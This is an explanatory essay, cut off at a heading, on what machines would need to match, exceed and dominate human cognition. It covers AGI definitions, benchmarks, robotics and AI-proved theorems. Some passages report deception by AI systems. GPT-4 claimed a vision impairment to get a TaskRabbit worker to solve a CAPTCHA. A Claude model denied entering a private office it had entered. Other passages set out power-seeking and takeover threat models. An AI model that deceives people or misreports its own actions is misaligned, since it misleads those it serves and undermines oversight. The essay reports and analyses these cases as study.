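# What a machine would need in order to match human cognition, exceed it and dominate people

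## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people do with their minds. Cognition means these mental activities, such as recognising a face, following an argument, remembering an appointment or learning a trade. People have discussed what such machines would do to society for at least as long as the field has existed. A recurring worry is that a machine will match human cognition, then exceed it, and use the power its superior ability gives it to dominate the people who built it.

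This question involves four claims, and each can be true even if the next is false. Writers often treat them as one, as if anyone who accepted the first had to accept the last.

A machine could in principle match human cognition without exceeding it. Such a program would be exactly as good as an average office worker at everything the worker does in her head, and better at nothing. Any real machine is unlikely to fit this description, because computers already calculate and recall far better than people do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the first system that reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman on many of them from the start.

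Exceeding people does not automatically bring power. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement may out-think every guard and still be unable to open the door. The machine counterpart is a superb problem-solver on a computer with no network connection, whose operators read its answers and decide what to do with them. (A prisoner can of course talk to the guards. How far talk would get a machine is a further question, and a serious one.)

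A machine can have power over people without dominating them. Software that balances a national electricity grid has considerable power over daily life, since one wrong command could black out a city, but it dominates nobody as long as the engineers can overrule it.

A machine can also exceed people at one task without matching human cognition in general. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any living person and matches human cognition at nothing else. A machine might therefore come to dominate people without first matching them. The dangerous systems described in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, but could be hopeless at everything else.

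### Capability, propensity and control

A machine's capability is what it can do when given a task, and its propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. A locksmith, for example, can enter most of the houses in town but may have little propensity to do so. A high score on a test of hacking skill is therefore no evidence that a system would hack anything unasked, and a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about what the system could do if it behaved badly.

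An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions toward a goal, usually through software tools such as a web browser. Carlsmith uses a stricter notion, agentic planning, in which a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, qualifies because it models the game and picks moves that lead toward a win. A thermostat does not qualify. Neither does a program that only writes out a business plan on request, because it does not choose its words to make a business succeed.

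AlphaGo models only the Go board, so people don't fear it. It lacks strategic awareness, an understanding of the world good enough to judge how gaining or losing power would affect one's goals. By Carlsmith's rough test, a system has strategic awareness if it can say, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses that same understanding when it plans.

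Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money, computers, allies and legal authority all count. A takeover is the act of AI systems seizing enough power to end human control. Domination is a lasting condition in which people can no longer decide their own future if a machine opposes them. A takeover might not lead to domination, just as a coup can collapse within a week. Domination might also happen without a takeover, if governments and firms handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

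Extinction is different from domination. Chimpanzees, a common comparison in this literature, are still alive, but people decide how much forest they keep. Humanity could likewise survive, perhaps in comfort, while dominated by machines it could not overrule. Conversely, a careless laboratory might release an AI-designed pathogen that killed everyone without any machine having ruled people. Carlsmith separates these ideas in the formal argument. One premise is that power-seeking by AI systems permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Another, with its own probability, is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

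### How the term AGI changed its meaning

A machine that matches human cognition is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The first known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which defines AGI as AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They do not have to be conscious. Gubrud was concerned about arms races. People limit how fast a country can produce weapons, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent to fight, and machines that replaced human brains would remove that limit. Such machines would also need no breaks and no twenty-year education, so Gubrud thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing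 human capability. The paper also reports the view that people may have to change along with the machines to escape "domination by our intellectual superiors".

AI researchers arrived at the same phrase separately. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", a title Goertzel knew would cause offence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without having heard of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001, but Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so".

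Goertzel had two objections to the rival term, "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, which was a strong chess player. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book's definition of AGI required a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to be able to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

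The definition that later became the best known leaves out learning. The Charter of OpenAI, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine must therefore beat people at this work, not just equal them. One odd result is that an ability nobody pays for does not count, however central it is to human thought. Another is that the target moves with the economy, because if machines make a task so cheap that it is worth very little, the task makes up a smaller share of valuable work. And a program without a body cannot lay bricks or lift a patient, so whether it could meet the definition depends heavily on how one reads "most". In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published newer principles (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*) that keep the mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone but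 do not define AGI.

A dispute over whether AGI exists may be a dispute about what the word means. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its newest model might qualify, the science journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. The most useful definition for the question of human cognition is an AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of human cognition. This definition still needs to specify which humans. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard, while Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult.

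### Breadth and level

A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do, and its level of performance is how well it does them. Much of the confusion comes from treating the two as a single scale of intelligence, with AGI as one point on it. Musser's examples show how independent they are. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. A narrow AI system performs well on one kind of task but cannot transfer the skill to others, and "narrow" refers only to its range of tasks.

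In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a grid, with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels as percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for "competent", the 90th for "expert", the 99th for "virtuoso", and better than everyone for "superhuman". AlphaGo is classed as a narrow virtuoso, and the chatbots of 2024 as general systems at the "emerging" level, below competent. Autonomy is a separate axis in this scheme, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, whereas OpenAI's Charter includes it in the definition of AGI.

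Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the division of AI into narrow and general too coarse, because systems differ by degrees in how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts the five degrees of generality that they proposed instead. Carlsmith objects that the contrast between narrow and general AI too easily confuses the ability to perform tasks with the ability to learn them. A newborn child can perform almost no tasks but can learn almost any, while a program could have thousands of skills and no way of acquiring another. Whether to call such a program general is partly a matter of taste, but its inability to learn would matter a great deal in a contest with people, who would keep changing their tactics.

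It is possible to fold breadth and level back into one number, at least on paper. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter did so in 2007 with a score that adds up an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the agent's expected reward on the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks get more weight. A calculator scores poorly however fast it divides, because division is only a small part of the sum. Nobody can compute the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum on which AGI needs no precise threshold. That seems fair, but two systems with the same score might fail at quite different tasks, and those failures could matter more than the total when the question is about power.

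Superintelligence goes further, requiring both breadth and a high level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Carlsmith, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then let it do the work. AlphaGo falls far short because it is superhuman in only one domain. Even a system that met this stricter definition would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit what any intelligence can do.

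### Two lists of human abilities

Judging whether a machine matches human cognition requires a list of what human cognition includes. Two groups have each published such a list, along with a method for comparing AI systems with people.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from psychology's work on intelligence tests, rests on more than a century of factor analysis. This statistical technique looks for test scores that rise and fall together across many people and attributes them to a shared underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as visual processing beneath it, and many narrow abilities beneath those. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains for assessing machines and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. The theory has a long record with human beings, but factor analysis detects abilities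 in which people differ. Something that every healthy adult does equally well leaves hardly any trace in the scores, even though a machine may be unable to do it.

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites in which the building blocks work together. They define each faculty by what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so.

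The lists overlap, though the correspondence is loose. Parentheses mark an ability that has no heading of its own.

| Area | Hendrycks and colleagues: ten domains | Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception |
| Producing output | (writing, speech and images, under other domains) | Generation |
| Written language | Reading and writing ability | (under perception and generation) |
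| Focusing and holding in mind | Working memory | Attention |
| Acquiring knowledge and skill | Long-term memory storage | Learning |
| Keeping and recalling it | General knowledge; long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Working things out | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematical ability | Reasoning; problem solving |
| Planning and self-monitoring | (planning, under on-the-spot reasoning) | Executive functions; metacognition |
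| Understanding other people | (theory of mind, under on-the-spot reasoning) | Social cognition |
| Speed | Speed | (a separate measurement) |

Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also left out the specialist know-how that employers pay for, and they describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI". A machine could therefore get a perfect score on their measure and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

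Burnell and colleagues include motor control, whether of a body or a robot, under generation, along with computer control. They mention touch and smell only as senses that might help a machine cook or work in a factory. Speed is not one of their ten categories because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it everywhere, since a self-driving car, for example, fails if it identifies a hazard too late. The taxonomy also excludes propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, which need separate tests.

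Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiments that would connect each faculty to practical performance have not yet been done. They also expect machines to develop abilities outside any list of human faculties. Some machines already have such abilities, for example perceiving their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

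## Perception and physical action

Perception is the ability to take in information from the surroundings and make sense of it. Burnell and colleagues divide it into two levels. Low-level perception picks up surface features, such as edges, colour, depth and motion in vision, or loudness, pitch and direction in hearing. High-level perception works out what those features represent, for example that a grey shape is a kettle, that there are three cups beside it and that a child is about to knock one over. The border between the levels is fuzzy, but a brain injury can impair high-level perception while sparing low-level perception. Some patients can copy a drawing line by line but not recognise the object in it.

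People also combine their senses, as when they match a voice to a moving mouth. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure this ability for every combination of senses, since a system could see and hear well but still fail to identify which of two people in a video is talking.

Unlike people, language models receive text directly, as short chunks of characters, without seeing it on a page or hearing it spoken. This process loses some information, which is one reason models that could summarise a contract have made mistakes in spelling common words.

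In this scheme, action means the ability to carry out a movement or a command well, as distinct from the ability to decide which one to attempt. A surgeon with a trembling hand, for example, may know exactly where to cut but cut badly. Action includes controlling a body, a robot or a computer, as well as using tools. The distinction between executing and deciding is useful because AI agents in 2026 tended to fail at one when they operated a computer and at the other when they operated a robot.

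### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers use the term Moravec's paradox for this pattern, in which the tasks people find effortless can be the hardest for machines.

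Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for why machines find seeing and moving harder than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. People see and move without effort because those skills are so well tuned, while abstract thought feels hard because the brain is not very good at it. Catching a ball therefore feels easier than long division, even though it takes far more computation.

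People also cannot explain how they do the things they find effortless. No one can write down the rules for recognising their mother's face the way a chess player can write down the rules of chess. This was a severe obstacle when programmers wrote AI systems by hand. It matters less now that systems learn from examples, but robots don't have enough examples to learn from. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with language models, which can learn from an internet's worth of text. Physical practice is also slow and sometimes expensive, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, cannot be undone the way a program can delete a failed proof.

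There is some reason to doubt Moravec's paradox, because people tend to remember the surprising cases, in which a task is easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse. Many tasks are hard for both or easy for both, and these go unremarked. The paradox is therefore safer as a claim about particular skills, which can be tested, than as a law.

The record of forecasts at least supports Moravec's pessimism. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of predictions about general-purpose robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020.

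### Seeing and hearing

When Hendrycks and colleagues assessed GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, it scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 10 for reading and writing, but 4 for visual processing and 6 for auditory processing. The visual tasks include recognising distorted images, noticing what is missing from an object, spotting an implausible event in a video clip and solving spatial puzzles. The auditory tasks include transcribing speech, keeping a beat and holding a conversation without awkward delays. Moravec would have predicted the weaker scores in perception, but they were an improvement on GPT-4, which had scored zero in both areas in 2023.

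Vision improved quickly in 2026, at least on some kinds of image. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model of that name, gives a score of 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's previous model scored 76.9 per cent. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets into a computer-readable form, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. Reading charts remained harder. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page on a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November, gives a score of 73.4 per cent on a chart-reading test, up from 44.8 per cent for the model's predecessor. The companies' tables compare models only with other models, so they don't show how close the models are to human vision.

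Models also became better at using what they see over long tasks. The technology news site The Decoder reported that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, played through the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Its predecessors had needed extra tools and data, such as maps of the game.

People make screens, charts and sheet music to be read, but they don't lay out kitchens to be easy for a camera to interpret. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures,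 so this figure doesn't indicate how often it would happen in a home. It does show that a model can know in words that toddlers should not have knives and still fail to recognise a situation where that applies.

This complicates the distinction between capability and propensity. A robot that hands over the knife because it has misread the scene has a perceptual problem, which changing its propensities will not fix. The same experiments also produced a failure of propensity. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

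### Working a computer

Most software agents deal with the physical world only through a screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests how well agents control a computer on 108 office and personal tasks. Skilled people need a median of about 1.6 hours per task, roughly 48 times as long as for tasks in the first version of the test.

In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim. It must follow a tutorial in a PDF, operate an outdated reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts, and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The agent must also find an employee's details in an old report and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A simulated user will answer if the agent asks.

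GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on this test, according to OpenAI. The score gives partial credit for each checkpoint a model passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task on average, so it is not the percentage of tasks completed. It covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the stricter measure, which counts a task only if the model passes every checkpoint.

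An agent's partial score can be much higher than its completion rate. An agent with an independent 97 per cent chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints would complete only about 44 per cent of such tasks. In June 2026 the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and completed 20.6 per cent of tasks. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists a later entry for Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9 per cent and a completion rate of 41.7 per cent, but on modified tasks with modified grading. For many purposes, such as submitting a claim to an accounts department, the completion rate is the measure that matters, because getting three-quarters of the form right does not get three-quarters of the claim paid.

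Partial scores have kept rising. Anthropic reports 89.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.5 per cent for Astra on a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, again on the offline tasks.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents of mid-2026 clicked and typed well, and most of their failures came from losing track of the job. They forgot constraints they had been given, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. They also struggled with some jobs that people found easy.

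They are also quick. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters Astra could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed". Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline set, while the human median on the full set was 1.6 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks are not quite the same, and because people presumably complete them while Astra may not always do so.

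### Working a robot

Engineers usually control a robot arm with a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements many times a second. The leading policies learn from recordings of robots at work. They are fast and fairly precise, but *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), a study of GPT-6, describes them as tied to their training data, which limits what they can do in unfamiliar tasks and places. A language model, by contrast, has a great deal of general knowledge about the world but hardly any training in controlling movement.

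*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model could control a robot directly in RoboDojo, a simulation with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. At each step Astra received three camera views and the position of the arms, then chose where the hands should go. Ordinary software with no learned skills turned its choices into joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.48 per cent of 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard reached 19.34 per cent, but Astra also had written task descriptions that those policies had not used. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.88 per cent with the same equipment.

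The average hides two very different sets of results:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra, success | Best specialised policy, success |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Stack blocks as told in words | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |
| Complete a set of game tiles | 0% | 90% |

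In the task in the last row, Astra understood the game but never completed the task in 50 attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe one attempt in which it correctly picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play. In the tower task, it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. It also missed objects on a moving conveyor belt. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak physical common sense, an implicit feel for contact, force and collisions, but their tests do not show whether Astra lacked the knowledge, saw the scene badly or was hampered by the controls.

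A model controlling a robot can succeed much more often when it has time to prepare and retry. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra studied recorded demonstrations before each task, wrote itself notes and small programs, and then had up to ten times the usual number of steps. Success on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent, mostly because Astra could notice a failed grasp and try again. Zhang and colleagues had found no benefit from showing the model a single demonstration, but letting it work through the training data beforehand does seem to help. On a set of humanoid-robot tasks, this preparation raised success from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent within the normal number of steps, though the benefit shrank as the tasks became less like the demonstrations.

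Newer models may need less help. In Anthropic's November figures for RoboDojo, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1. One update more than doubled Anthropic's result, so any list of what these models cannot do with a robot arm is likely to become outdated.

All of this happened in simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage. The joint team also ran Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including a humanoid and a wheeled machine with an arm. It did well at picking things up from a table and badly with soft materials, precise contact and long jobs. Allowing ten times as many steps mostly stopped working, because real machines wear out, mistakes can be dangerous and tasks have deadlines. Unsafe movements damaged equipment in the real-robot tests by Zhang and colleagues. In a household-style simulation where the clock kept running, Astra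 left the refrigerator open, and its view of the scene could also be out of date by the time it had decided what to do.

*VICTR* (2026), a study of a method for controlling robots, found much the same in a pilot test: Astra was already a capable planner, and physical execution was the bottleneck. One remedy is to pair Astra with a fast specialised policy that proposes movements for Astra to review and correct. This pair did substantially better than either a lone controller or a policy that followed a plan without feedback, but it cost a lot to run.

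A language model can also use a robot by programming it. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of its own researchers, none of them robotics experts, to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude finished its tasks in about half the time the other team took (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Claude on its own could not work out how to connect to the robot. By June 2026, a newer Claude working without people was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the teams had completed (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). This is an impressive engineering result but weaker evidence of dexterity, and Ilie and colleagues insist that robotics is far from solved.

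### Driving

Driving offers the best comparison between machines and people in an everyday physical skill. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, the taxis had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo, but the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study and the underlying crash reports are public.

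The human baseline covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or reading their messages, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare to compare over this many miles, since there is only a little over one US road death per 100 million miles. Still, these limitations don't easily account for such a large difference in injuries.

A Waymo car is a very narrow AI system. It can only drive, and only in areas the company has prepared, using lidar, detailed maps and, when needed, help from remote staff. Yet it does well at perceiving a busy street and moving through it, which is the kind of task Moravec thought would be hard for machines.

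Moravec's paradox therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The taxis and the specialised policy that built the tower show that machines can move skilfully, but systems that combine this skill with general knowledge remain rare. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240, yet it built the tower in only one of 50 attempts. Of the explanations for the paradox, the shortage of examples and the consequences of mistakes fit this pattern best. Evolution may explain why people build towers easily, but it does not explain why a machine with enough practice should struggle to do so.

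### Does general cognition need a body?

Researchers in embodied cognition hold that minds grow out of sensing and moving. A child, for example, learns what "heavy" and "spill" mean by carrying cups. If human cognition depends on such experience, a program that only reads and writes will never match it, however well it writes. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Stevan Harnad, 1990) compares a machine that handles only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters and never to the things they stand for.

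A classic experiment supports the idea that watching alone is not enough to develop visually guided movement. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, Held and Hein (1963) raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a patterned drum, pulling its partner in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked developed normal visually guided movement. At first, those that rode did not avoid a visible drop or put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface.

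In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers wasted effort on building detailed internal models, because the world is "its own best model" and is always up to date. A creature that keeps looking needs to remember less. Astra's trouble with a scene that changes while it is thinking illustrates the point.

None of this shows that thought in general requires a body. The kittens failed at tasks that involve moving about, where a lack of movement would be expected to matter most, and they recovered within days once they could walk freely. *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) found that people born without fully developed arms recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements as well as anyone else did, although they had never made such movements. This counts against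 the need for a particular kind of physical experience, but the participants still had bodies and eyes, so it doesn't count against the need for any physical experience at all.

The dictionary argument has also lost some of its force, because current models learn from images as well as text. Astra outscored 40 policies trained on robots, which would be strange if words and pictures had taught it nothing about the physical world. Zhang and colleagues did no robot training of their own, though OpenAI may have included some robot data in the model's original training. Supporters of embodiment can fairly reply that the pattern of results favours their view, since Astra did best on tasks that depended on meaning and struggled where people rely on years of handling things. The present evidence suggests that having a body helps a system learn physical skills, and may be hard to replace for that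 purpose, but is not necessary for reasoning or language.

A separate argument is that a machine needs a body to get anything done. Here the reply is more straightforward. A great deal of human work already passes through a keyboard, and a software agent can pay people to do the rest. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes an early test in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to have a CAPTCHA solved, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. (Human testers helped the model to operate the website.)

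A machine that hires people to act for it relies on their perception and judgement as well as their physical labour. The workers do what the machine cannot, so it has not matched their abilities. It also has to work at human speed and through people who can ask questions, refuse or call the police. Whether it could hold power under those conditions is a much harder question than whether it could get a parcel delivered.

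## Reasoning, memory, learning and social understanding

People do much of the work in a small office at a keyboard, so a machine doesn't need hands to do it. Suppose five surveyors let an AI system run their office for a month. The system sends invoices, pays suppliers, books site visits, answers clients and decides who gets the van. A competent person would find this easy, but it draws on many separate mental abilities, and a system can be brilliant at one while lacking another.

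### Telling the faculties apart

Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. Deduction gives conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. If a client had until 1 July to pay and has not paid by 5 July, the payment is late. Induction generalises from cases, as when a client has paid late six times and the system predicts a seventh late payment. Abduction infers the best explanation. For example, a client who pays £900 of a £1,000 bill may be disputing the £100 call-out fee.

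Recall can produce the same answers as reasoning. Most adults remember that seven times eight is 56 but have to work out that 47 times 83 is 3,901. It is hard to tell from outside whether a language model is recalling or reasoning, because its training text may have included a well-known puzzle along with the solution. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions slightly or ask similar new ones, so that a memorised answer is less useful.

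Learning means acquiring knowledge or skill, and memory means keeping it. A clerk who hears about a new tax rate but keeps applying the old one has failed to learn. If she applies the new rate on Monday but has forgotten it by Friday, her memory has failed.

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, for example to add a column of numbers. Long-term storage keeps information after attention has moved elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues class working memory as an executive function, despite its name, because it involves attention and sometimes reasoning as well as storage.

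Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal. They include planning, such as organising the week so that the payroll is ready before the bank's deadline; inhibition, such as holding back an angry reply; and flexibility, such as dropping the filing when a pipe bursts. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when a clerk realises she is unsure how to tax an overseas job. The two overlap when she acts on that doubt and stops to check, because some psychologists also count this as an executive function.

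Understanding people is also different from influencing them. Burnell and colleagues list theory of mind separately from social skills such as negotiation, persuasion and deception. A clerk might know why a client is upset and still be bad at calming him down. A standard reminder letter, whose author knew nothing about the recipients, gets thousands of people to pay.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

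AI systems solved a great many open problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. This largely rules out the possibility that they were just recalling proofs from their training data, since nobody had found those proofs before.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, seem to have no fast exact solution, so programmers use approximations. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large family for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as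 he had known her. She found that OpenAI's model had invented a completely new code (a way of encoding information) instead of using either of the two she might have expected.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture dates from 1991 and holds that waves can stay extremely focused only for a very short time, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and the key step was an auxiliary equation it constructed for the proof.

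Some results went against what most experts believed, so the models were not just repeating the consensus in their training text. One example concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. Researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent, and many were confident that it could come down to 2. OpenAI's models proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means roughly a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method and a hundred million if the exponent were 2. Aaronson had expected that proving any limit above 2 would be almost as hard as solving the P versus NP problem.

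Two companies also reached the same result within a day. Both proofs concern the permanent, a close relative of the determinant that students meet in algebra. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The change of sign looks trivial, but in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that for large tables the permanent is vastly harder to compute. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

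exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n however large k is, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound but the same conclusion.

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a number x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the estimate's error never exceeds a fixed multiple of √x · log x. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he produced with the company's model Claude. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines in Lean, a programming language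 for proofs that a computer can check.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work, which gives some idea of who did what. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system long ago. One proof relies on counting how many times a root repeats, which has no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas in a toy example and found the right setting for a full proof. He and Claude then looked at imitating the missing repetition by chaining theta lifts, a standard construction. Claude suggested that a sum with X terms needed a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

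### How people know the proofs are right

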